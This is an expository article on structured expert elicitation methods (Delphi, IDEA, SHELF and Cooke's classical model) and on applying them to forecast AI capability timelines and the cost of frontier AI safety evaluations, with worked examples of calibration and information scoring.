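# Structured expert elicitation for forecasting AI timelines and the cost of safety evaluations

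## What structured expert elicitation is and why AI forecasts use it

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for turning specialists' opinions into probability distributions that an analyst can score, combine and use in a model. Engineers and scientists use it for quantities that nobody has been able to measure, such as the failure rate of a safety valve that has rarely had to open. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reserve it for cases where existing data and models cannot provide the information needed.

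People who forecast artificial intelligence try to estimate the date when an AI system will first reach some defined capability and the yearly cost of testing the most advanced ("frontier") systems for safety. The question a forecast is meant to answer is called the target question. In a structured elicitation, the analyst words the target question so that two readers would agree on what counts as the answer, asks each expert for several values with probabilities attached, and combines the replies by a rule chosen beforehand. In the stricter versions, the analyst also asks calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analyst already knows or soon will. The analyst uses the replies to judge how far to trust each expert.

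### Distributions, quantiles and calibration

Suppose a friend asks a woman who often drives to the airport how long tomorrow's drive will take. If she gives only her single best guess, "about 45 minutes", the friend can't tell from it when to leave. She might instead give a 5% chance that the drive takes 35 minutes or less, a 50% chance that it takes 45 or less, and a 95% chance that it takes 80 or less. Those three times are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. In symbols, if *T* is the true duration, *q* is the 5% quantile when P(*T* ≤ *q*) = 0.05. Together the quantiles roughly describe a subjective probability distribution, which is what one person believes about a quantity given what that person knows. Hers is lopsided because a traffic jam can add an hour, while an empty road can save only a few minutes.

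Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile for how long each of 100 drives will take, about five drives will take less time than her 5% quantile, about five will take more than her 95% quantile, and about half will take less than her median. She is overconfident if thirty drives fall outside the range between her 5% and 95% quantiles, and her ranges are too wide if none do.

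She could also be well calibrated by reading the same three numbers off last year's log every morning. A neighbour who checks the roadworks and gives narrower ranges that are right just as often is more useful. Analysts use the term "informativeness" for how narrow a forecaster's ranges are.

A single forecast proves almost nothing about an expert's calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges miss the true value one time in ten. The first AI system with a given capability arrives only once, so analysts have to check an expert's calibration on other questions.

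### Polls, markets and trend lines

An opinion poll counts every answer equally, which suits a study of what a population thinks but is a weaker way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, reviews the main surveys of AI researchers. According to the report, surveys capture the spread of opinion in the field but are sensitive to wording. In one 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Pollsters also have no way to tell which respondents, if any, are worth believing. An analyst running an elicitation can question a dozen people at length, test them, and ask for their reasons.

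In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Traders make money by being right, and prices move within hours of news. But Sarma and colleagues note that a question that resolves decades away ties up a bettor's money until then. They also note that a market needs a criterion someone can verify, which tends to reduce a broad idea like general intelligence to something narrower and easier to reach. For the cost of safety evaluations, a market might have no way to settle the bet, because much of the spending happens inside companies that need not publish it.

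Trend extrapolation appears to need no expert opinion. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe its best-known success in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the human champion in 1997. Chess had thirty years of data and one rating scale for people and machines, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no comparable metric for broad machine intelligence. The experts they polled still leaned towards statistical methods supplemented by judgement, which seems right wherever a good data series exists. Elicitation is for the questions that the data leave open, including how likely it is that the trend will change.

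### From Delphi to tested experts

The method grew out of military planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded in 1948 chiefly to advise the US Air Force. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a RAND study of November 1951 used a questionnaire to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. One expert answered 167, and another gave more than twice that number.

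*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes RAND's Delphi procedure, which aims to obtain the most reliable consensus possible from a group of experts through repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) gives its three defining features: the experts see one another's opinions without names attached, the organisers return a statistical summary after each round, and the group's answer is itself a statistic, such as the median. Anonymity was meant to limit the influence of persuasive talkers and make it easier for experts to change their minds. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. It also suggests giving some experts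 more weight than others.

An early Delphi study, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), included a forecast about AI. Gordon and Helmer collected replies from 82 people on six panels, using four questionnaires about two months apart, on events up to fifty years away. They asked the automation panel when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and recorded the year by which each respondent gave this a 50% chance. In the third round, the median was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the wording between rounds, so some of the narrowing may reflect a clearer question rather than better knowledge.

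1990 passed without such a machine. Across all the questions that the organisers repeated, the final spread was typically five eighths of the original. This narrowing shows that the experts agreed more, which does not necessarily mean that their forecasts became more accurate. The spread also leaves out how unsure each expert was. If all the members of a panel named 1990 as their midpoint, there would be no spread, even if each of them thought the event could come at any time in the next century.

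Ten years later, RAND itself published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. It called for more rigorous questionnaire methods instead.

Nuclear engineers made expert judgement an explicit input to risk calculations. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1975, estimated the probability of serious accidents by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators. Operating records were thin for many of these, so the study team drew on engineering judgement. They expressed each rate as a distribution and used simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the final result. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. Nobody had checked whether ranges obtained in this way were wide enough.

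From the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke, working in Delft, insisted that analysts test experts on questions with known answers before relying on them for unknown ones. His procedure, the classical model, uses the test results to weight the experts' judgments. Colson and Cooke count 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, and report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Cooke was assessing his own method, and the figure favors his case for testing. But these specialists were answering questions from their own fields, and the count would have to be badly wrong for their untested ranges to look safe.

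### The two targets

A date forecast is clear only if the capability it names is clear. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first existence, probably inside the company that built the system, from its wide use in products and its measurable effects on the economy. The target here is first existence. Years may separate the three stages, so a researcher who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 do not necessarily disagree.

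Forecasters can specify a capability precisely by using a time horizon. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system may need only minutes, so the time horizon does not measure how long it can run. "The first year in which a system reaches a one-week horizon at 80%, on software tasks" is a usable target question once the analyst has also fixed the set of tasks.

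Forecasters also need a definition of the cost they are estimating, starting with what a safety evaluation involves. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. To test whether a system can break into computer networks, for example, evaluators decide what level of skill would worry them and write tasks that require it. They build an isolated network for the system to attack, give the system tools, and run many attempts, because the same system may fail once and succeed the next time. Someone then has to grade the results, and for open-ended tasks specialists often have to read long records of what the system did.

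To test for a tendency, evaluators place the system in a situation where it could deceive its user or exceed its instructions, and observe how often it does. To test safeguards, they try to get help that the developer has trained the system to refuse. A score alone is hard to interpret, so careful evaluators also pay for a human baseline, a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks. Sarma and colleagues point out that existing baselines are often not rigorous enough for a reliable comparison.

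### Why data alone do not settle either target

Forecasters have only a few years of data. METR's series of time horizons starts with systems from 2019, and there is even less data on testing costs. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy tying safety measures to dangerous capabilities in September 2023; OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Even a complete set of accounts from all three companies would give a forecaster only three or four yearly figures for testing under such policies, and many different curves would fit so few points.

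Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts roughly 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, where a two-point difference is weak evidence of which model is better. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions in training rather than from greater ability, since in one study GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time. When evaluators replace a test with a harder one, the old and new scores do not form a single series. Annual spending on the two tests does not form a single series either, because the money pays for a different measurement.

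AI has few precedents, and forecasters disagree about which ones apply. Factories took decades to gain much productivity from electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that no forecast of artificial general intelligence had yet resolved, so nobody could rank forecasters by their record on that question.

Experts work from the same sparse record, but they can add knowledge that no public data series contains, such as how a research programme is going or how many staff a new test required. They can also state a probability that the trend will break. Gordon and Helmer's more modest argument still holds. Planners will use intuitive forecasts of the distant future whatever anyone advises, so they had better collect those forecasts systematically. Gordon and Helmer conceded that their method could not be expected to uncover unanticipated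 breakthroughs.

### The driver that the targets share

A driver is a quantity that helps determine a target. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is a driver of both targets here. As that length increases, the capability date gets closer, almost by definition. Testing also becomes more expensive, because once every system passes a test, evaluators have to write longer tasks to find the limit of what the systems can do.

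The effect is clearest in the human baseline. Suppose evaluators want three skilled people to attempt each of 50 tasks. The baseline needs 150 hours of skilled work if each task takes an hour, and 6,000 if each takes a forty-hour week. Sarma and colleagues put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about seven months for 2019–2025, with signs of a faster pace since. Even at seven months, the horizon grows from one hour to forty in a little over three years. Longer attempts by the AI system also use more computing and leave longer records to grade.

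Costs may rise less than fortyfold, because evaluators can use fewer long tasks, estimate some task lengths without timing people, or have other AI systems do part of the grading. The experts need to estimate how much this would save. But a forecaster who treats the two targets as unrelated will generate futures in which AI systems can do a month's work unaided, yet testing them costs the same as when they could do only an hour's. Such futures deserve little weight, and the forecaster can only give them that by modelling the factor that drives both targets.

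A full study has six stages. The analyst asks the experts for quantiles, scores their answers to calibration questions, and combines their distributions into one for each quantity. The analyst then links the drivers so that values that tend to occur together also do so in the model. Next comes a simulation, which draws many sets of driver values and computes the date and cost for each. Finally, the analyst checks the forecasts against events as they occur.

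## How experts are asked for numbers

Preparing an elicitation often takes longer than questioning the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to question one group on at most 20 to 30 quantities. During preparation, the analyst finds the experts, words the questions, and teaches people who rarely think in probabilities how to answer with them. The guide was written for ecologists, but little of its advice is specific to ecology.

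### Choosing the experts

Reputation is a poor guide to whose estimates will be accurate. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) re-examined a test in which 58 experts had answered thirteen questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey of a given reef would find. The monitoring data later showed that some individuals had beaten their group's average, but their credentials and demographic data could not have identified them beforehand. The IDEA guide by Hemming and colleagues therefore counts anyone who understands the questions as qualified. It recommends 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12.

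Surveys on AI progress have usually selected experts by publication. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Anyone can check this criterion, but it selects for skill at AI research. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack forecasting experience or knowledge of the non-technical forces that drive the field. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, adds that many respondents to the earlier surveys had built a vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and might never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms. The mix of respondents also affects the results, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at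 every task 11 years earlier than the others did. A panel on time horizons would do better with a mix of people who train large models, people who measure them, people who know the supply of chips and money, and a few forecasters with good records.

The experts on the cost of safety evaluations are people who have budgeted for a test, hired specialists for a human baseline, or paid the computing bill, and an analyst can't find them through publication lists. Many work for organisations with a stake in the answer. An evaluator seeking funds and a developer hoping to avoid mandatory testing both have a reason to give a high figure, so their errors may not cancel out. The analyst can at least record conflicts of interest to warn readers.

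### Wording the questions and training the experts

"How expensive will AI safety testing be in 2028?" is too vague to settle. A usable version might read: "In 2026 US dollars, how much will the developer that spends the most on safety evaluations spend on them in calendar year 2028, including staff, computing, contractors and human baselines, but excluding the cost of building safeguards?" The analyst also has to name the source that will settle the question, such as audited accounts that the developers agree to share. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft for ambiguities, and asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day.

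The quantity an analyst wants is sometimes a poor one to ask experts about. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan (2019) describes a workshop he led in 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. The project needed the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes, among people aged 85 and over in 2035. Good data already existed on the rate per thousand in 2012 and on the future population, so he asked five specialists only for the percentage change in the rate. An analyst forecasting evaluation costs could likewise ask experts how many hours a baseline attempt will take and get hourly pay from existing contracts.

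Practitioners disagree about when to show the experts the evidence. In SHELF, one of the three protocols described below, the experts review a dossier before they give any numbers. This counters the availability heuristic, the habit of giving most weight to what comes easily to mind, such as recent evidence or one's own work. The IDEA guide recommends holding background material back until after the first answers, because people drift towards any figure they have just seen. AI forecasters have one dominant trend line, the doubling time of METR's time horizon, and an expert who sees it first will probably repeat it with small changes. Holding it back for one round seems better here, because the analyst learns what the experts would have said without it, and they still see it before their final answers.

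It is easy to give experts too little training. The European Food Safety Authority emailed detailed instructions to the experts in its first attempt at a Delphi study with probabilities. According to O'Hagan, it was clear from the answers that the experts had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them, and the attempt failed. Practice questions about the weather or share prices are a simple precaution, since the experts soon find out how they did.

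### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Delphi's founders at RAND collected estimates as single numbers. The food safety authority now recommends a version of Delphi that keeps the anonymous rounds but collects probability distributions. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, a median, and the two quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. After the last round, a formula combines the experts' final distributions.

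IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It is a Delphi with two rounds and a real conversation in between:

1. The experts research the questions alone and send in private estimates. They may consult anyone except one another.
2. The analyst corrects obvious slips, such as an answer in tonnes where the question said kilograms, and shows everyone a chart of the estimates under codenames. A facilitator then asks what could make the true value high or low. The group tries to settle what the question means and to share evidence, and nobody has to agree.
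3. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

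In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, four to eight experts usually meet in one room for a day. Each first writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator then asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside that range. An expert who would not suspect a mistake in the report should widen the range. The experts then write down their medians and quartiles, reveal them, and argue about the differences. Finally, they agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion. In O'Hagan's workshop, the group gave a probability of 0.2 that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%. The software first fitted a symmetrical curve, which the experts rejected in favour of a lopsided one that better matched their beliefs.

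O'Hagan prefers SHELF partly because its result is a belief that someone, even an imaginary person, could hold, whereas an average of five distributions may match nobody's opinion. That is a fair philosophical point, but someone forecasting evaluation costs will care more about whether the numbers are good, and SHELF depends heavily on whoever runs the meeting. O'Hagan calls for an experienced facilitator, but according to SHELF's website, an untrained one should manage by following the documentation carefully. O'Hagan's own record leaves out an important explanation. Four of his five experts had individually put the chance of a rise above 4% at 0.25 or more, but the group settled on 0.2. He questioned the figure at the time and the experts gave reasons, but nobody wrote them down.

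Nobody yet knows which protocol produces the most accurate distributions. A fair trial would have to randomly assign many real experts to protocols and repeat this over many questions with known answers, which O'Hagan says people have regarded as impractical. For AI forecasts, IDEA has the practical advantages of working by email with experts on several continents and producing a final answer from each expert, which the analyst can score and weight.

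### The four-step question

For each quantity, IDEA's organisers ask the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and a best estimate, in that order. They then ask how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values.

Different experts will name different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales every interval to a common one, usually 80% or 90%. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best estimate, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the common level, then:

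- new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*
- new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert's best estimate for the cost of a human baseline is $400,000, and the expert is 60% confident that the cost will fall between $200,000 and $900,000. To get a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from the best estimate by 90/60, or 1.5. The new lower bound is $300,000 below the best estimate, at $100,000, and the new upper bound is $750,000 above it, at $1,150,000. If the formula gives an impossible value, such as a negative cost, the analyst cuts the interval off at the nearest possible value.

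Experts are asked for a confidence level, even though it is later replaced, because people are bad at producing an interval for a probability that someone else has chosen. O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, a trip of about 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people have one range in mind for "very likely" and give it whatever percentage they are asked for. This would help explain studies in which ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so as rarely as 65%. With the fourth question, experts can give the range that comes naturally and then say how confident they are in it. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study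 by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues which found that this reduced overconfidence, even after the ranges were rescaled. O'Hagan instead avoids extreme percentages and relies on medians and quartiles.

The rescaling can make intervals too narrow, which matters for risky forecasts. If an expert's belief follows a bell curve, widening a 60% interval to 90% takes a factor of about 1.95, but the formula multiplies by only 1.5. This does little harm when the chart only starts a discussion, and experts can correct their bounds in the second round. It does more harm if the analyst feeds the rescaled bounds into a model as 5% and 95% quantiles. Hemming and colleagues treated the bounds that way in the reef test, and only 23 of the 58 experts passed a statistical test of calibration. Some of those failures may have come from the formula rather than the experts.

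The fourth question makes little sense for a single event, such as whether a system will reach a one-week time horizon by 2028, because the answer would be a probability about a probability. For such events, IDEA's organisers ask only for a lowest, a highest and a best probability. Many practitioners believe that naming the bounds makes people think harder about the best estimate, but Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) say in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that this still needs more research.

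### Anchors and group pressure

Anchoring means starting from a number that is already at hand and adjusting too little. O'Hagan demonstrated it in ten of his courses. He asked participants for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered the 8 million question first, and about 90 answered the 2 million question first. Those who saw the larger number first gave higher probabilities for both, on average, and the same pattern appeared in every course with one small exception. The participants were not a random sample, but O'Hagan had randomised the order of the questions, so the order is the likely cause.

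IDEA and SHELF both ask for the extremes first, because an expert who begins with a best guess tends to build a narrow range around it. SHELF's facilitators also avoid suggesting any values in the first round, so that the only anchors are the expert's own. O'Hagan expects the low and high anchors to roughly cancel when the expert chooses a median. That is plausible, but his census experiment shows only that anchoring bias exists, and doesn't show that this order of questions removes it.

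Group pressure takes several forms. Junior people defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker can dominate, and the wish to agree can leave a group more certain than its knowledge justifies, which psychologists call groupthink. Delphi's organisers deal with this by keeping the experts apart. In IDEA the experts talk, but they give their second estimates privately and don't have to defend changing their minds. SHELF's experts meet face to face, so much depends on the facilitator, who draws out the quieter members and avoids inviting anyone likely to defer to another expert. The facilitator also compares the group's final answer with the individual ones. If the group is much more certain than the spread of its members' answers suggests, and nothing in the discussion explains why, groupthink is a likely cause.

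The evidence favours letting experts talk to each other. Discussion and feedback improved the final answers in the reef test, and Hemming and colleagues cite research in which adding one discussion to a standard Delphi made answers more accurate. The case for SHELF's imaginary observer rests on experience. O'Hagan reports that his experts have always agreed on what the observer would believe, but such consistent agreement might reflect groupthink.

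### How wording moved the AI Impacts forecasts

Grace and colleagues expected wording to matter, so they gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half usually got fixed years and estimated how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view would describe the same distribution either way. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

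Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves into one forecast. They gave both versions of the question equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. The published median of 2047 depends partly on that choice. With only one version, the survey would have reported a date near 2040 or near 2057.

The gap may arise from a habit O'Hagan describes, in which people spread probability fairly evenly over whatever categories they see. He asked one group for the chance that China would win fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics, and the average answer was 0.077. When he split the same outcome into two categories for another group, the two probabilities added up to 0.104. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may likewise move some probability to the later decades because the question mentions them. If so, the fixed-probability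 version is safer, since respondents have to supply the years themselves. But the Olympic sample was small, and nobody has tested this explanation on the AI surveys.

The other gap is between "every task" and the full automation of labour, which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, although they should be close if, as is arguable, an occupation is just a set of tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents to the occupations version first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only respondents to the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue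 without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He cites the 2016 survey, in which researchers who were asked when an image-sorting task would have a 50% chance of being solved said 2020, while those who were asked how likely it was to be solved by 2026 also said 50%. His reading fits the evidence well, and it is the best argument for questioning a dozen people thoroughly instead of thousands briefly. Each survey respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none had the chance to notice the contradiction. In a small panel, the facilitator can ask the same expert both questions, point out the contradiction, and ask which answer she stands by.

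### Finding questions worth asking

Even a well-worded question can waste an expert's time if the answer would change nobody's mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute used interviews to try to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In about an hour, each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events that would shift it and, for each event, gave a new probability assuming it had happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

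They then measured how informative each question was, which depends on how much an answer would change a forecaster's estimate and how likely that answer is. Suppose a forecaster gives some outcome a 10% chance, and thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing a warning sign that would raise that estimate to 30%. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate must fall to 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. That question is worth asking, but it would be nearly worthless if the chance of the sign were one in a million, however alarming the sign.

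Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions alongside popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The ninefold figure is fragile. Only seven of the eight forecasters rated most of the comparison questions, and all eight thought extinction very unlikely, at about 0.25% on average. A single question, about whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, their money or the internet, supplied roughly two fifths of the new set's total score for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues note that its rank was partly due to one forecaster's strong opinion. The same eight people had also helped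 screen the 75 questions, so the new set partly reflected their preferences, while the researchers had picked the website questions mainly for popularity. Specialists disagreed with the superforecasters about some questions. For 2030, a question about AI systems making purchases on their own ranked second among specialists and last among superforecasters. The ratings also measure how far people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how far they will.

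Still, questions designed to be informative probably do better than questions that happened to be popular, and the method is easy to apply to other forecasts. An analyst could ask evaluators which events before the end of 2027 would most change their forecast of testing costs in 2030. One might say it depends on whether anyone pays for a human baseline on week-long tasks, and another on whether regulators accept grading by AI systems. McCaslin and colleagues found the full process laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. Questions that resolve early would also let the analyst score the experts long before 2030.

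## How experts are scored and their answers combined

After the last round of questions, the analyst may have a dozen distributions for each quantity and must combine them into one for the forecasting model. Averaging them equally is quick, but it gives an expert whose ranges rarely contain the true value as much influence as one whose ranges usually do. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst instead weights each expert by the product of a calibration score and an information score.

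### The calibration score

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the formulas for experts who state 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares of true values in these intervals are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After *N* calibration questions, the analyst counts where the true values fell and writes down the observed shares, *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). The relative entropy of *s* to *p* measures how far apart they are:

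*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

This is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is then

P(χ²₃ > 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the usual yardstick for how far counts in four categories stray from their expected values by chance. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck alone, have a record at least this far off. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Cooke now calls it "statistical accuracy", because engineers took "calibration" to mean that the analyst was adjusting the experts' answers.

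Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions. Three of the true values fall below Ana's 5% quantile, two between her 5% quantile and her median, three between her median and her 95% quantile, and two above her 95% quantile. Her counts are (3, 2, 3, 2), so half the true values fell outside her 5% to 95% ranges, which should contain nine in ten. The relative entropy is 0.531, multiplying by 20 gives 10.6, and her score is about 0.014. Ben's counts are (0, 5, 5, 0). His relative entropy is 0.105, which gives 2.1 and a score of about 0.55. Ben's ranges may be slightly too wide, since they contained all ten values, but a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would also contain all ten 35% of the time.

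### The information score and the weight

Ben could have earned his 0.55 with ranges too wide to be of any use, so the analyst also scores how much each expert's distribution tells the reader. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest 5% quantile and the highest 95% quantile that anyone on the panel gave, stretches this range to include the true value if it is known, and adds a tenth of its width at each end. Someone who knew nothing more might spread probability evenly over the whole range. The information score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution to that flat one:

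Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

where *r*ₖ is the fraction of the range that the expert's *k*th interval covers. The analyst averages this over the questions. If the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as costs might, the usual advice is to make the background flat on a logarithmic scale instead.

Hanea and Nane calculate the score for several example estimates of percentages, on a range from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. But quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though the outer two are three times as far apart as in the first example. The score is high because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. So the score measures how concentrated a distribution is, which is not quite the same as how narrow its range is.

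An expert's unadjusted weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff, α. The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. Suppose Ana gives much narrower ranges than Ben, so her information score is 2.0 and his is 0.8. Her calibration score is so much lower than his that her product is only 0.028, while his is 0.44. Without a cutoff, she gets 6% of the weight and he gets 94%. Experts can rarely make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

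The analyst usually chooses the cutoff α by trying each expert's calibration score in turn, scoring the resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value that gives the best result. With a cutoff, experts get the highest expected score over a long series of questions only by stating what they really believe. In a common variant, the analyst calculates a separate weight for each question, using the expert's information score on that question. An expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic then counts for less on that question.

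The cutoff can exclude most of the experts. Colson and Cooke describe a study of what invasive species brought by ships had cost the US Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use in 2006, and government agencies later published the answers in their annual reports. The calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to less than one in a hundred million, and the expert with the highest information score had the worst calibration. Two experts received all the weight, at 65% and 35%. Their weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93 on the same questions, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine. The two methods gave similar medians for the target questions, but the equal average's 90% ranges were 34% wider.

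It is awkward to tell seven specialists that their answers have zero weight, and they would be right to think that their medians had not counted. Hanea and Nane correctly point out that a zero often means others on the panel had already supplied the same knowledge, and that every expert still helps to set the range over which the analyst spreads the distributions.

### How much ten questions can show

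Experts usually answer ten calibration questions, which is enough to identify a very bad expert but not to rank the decent ones. No expert can score a perfect 1 on ten questions, because no set of whole-number counts matches the expected shares exactly. The best possible record, (1, 4, 4, 1), scores 0.83, and a perfect score needs at least 20 questions.

Small coincidences can also change the score a lot. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts with identical answers, except that four of one expert's medians happen to equal the true values. The formula counts a value equal to the median as lying below it, so that expert's counts become (1, 6, 2, 1) and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39, even though the expert did better by ordinary standards. Hanea and Nane advise against interpreting differences between scores that are well above 0.05.

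Poorly calibrated experts can also pass. An expert with counts of (2, 3, 3, 2) still scores 0.10, even though four of the ten values fell outside the 90% ranges. A plain count of hits and misses is harsher, since a calibrated expert would miss four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The classical model is more lenient because its score also depends on whether the values fall evenly on either side of the median, and this expert did well there. An expert can also do well by luck. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than two out of ten. The chi-squared formula is an approximation for large *N*, and Hanea and Nane found in simulations that it fits poorly at ten questions and well at a hundred, which is more than any panel would answer. They recommend at least 15, provided that the experts have a full day and no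 more than 35 target questions.

However, real experts are often so poorly calibrated that even an insensitive test can detect it. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, more than half of the experts had calibration scores below 0.005, and about a third had scores below 0.0001.

### Do performance weights work on new questions?

A weighted combination will usually look good on the questions that determined its weights. The proper test would be to compare it with the true values of the target questions, but these rarely become known. Colson and Cooke report that the true values became known in only two of the 45 studies in an earlier database and in none of the 33 studies. Researchers therefore split the calibration questions, calculate the weights from one part, and test the combination on the rest.

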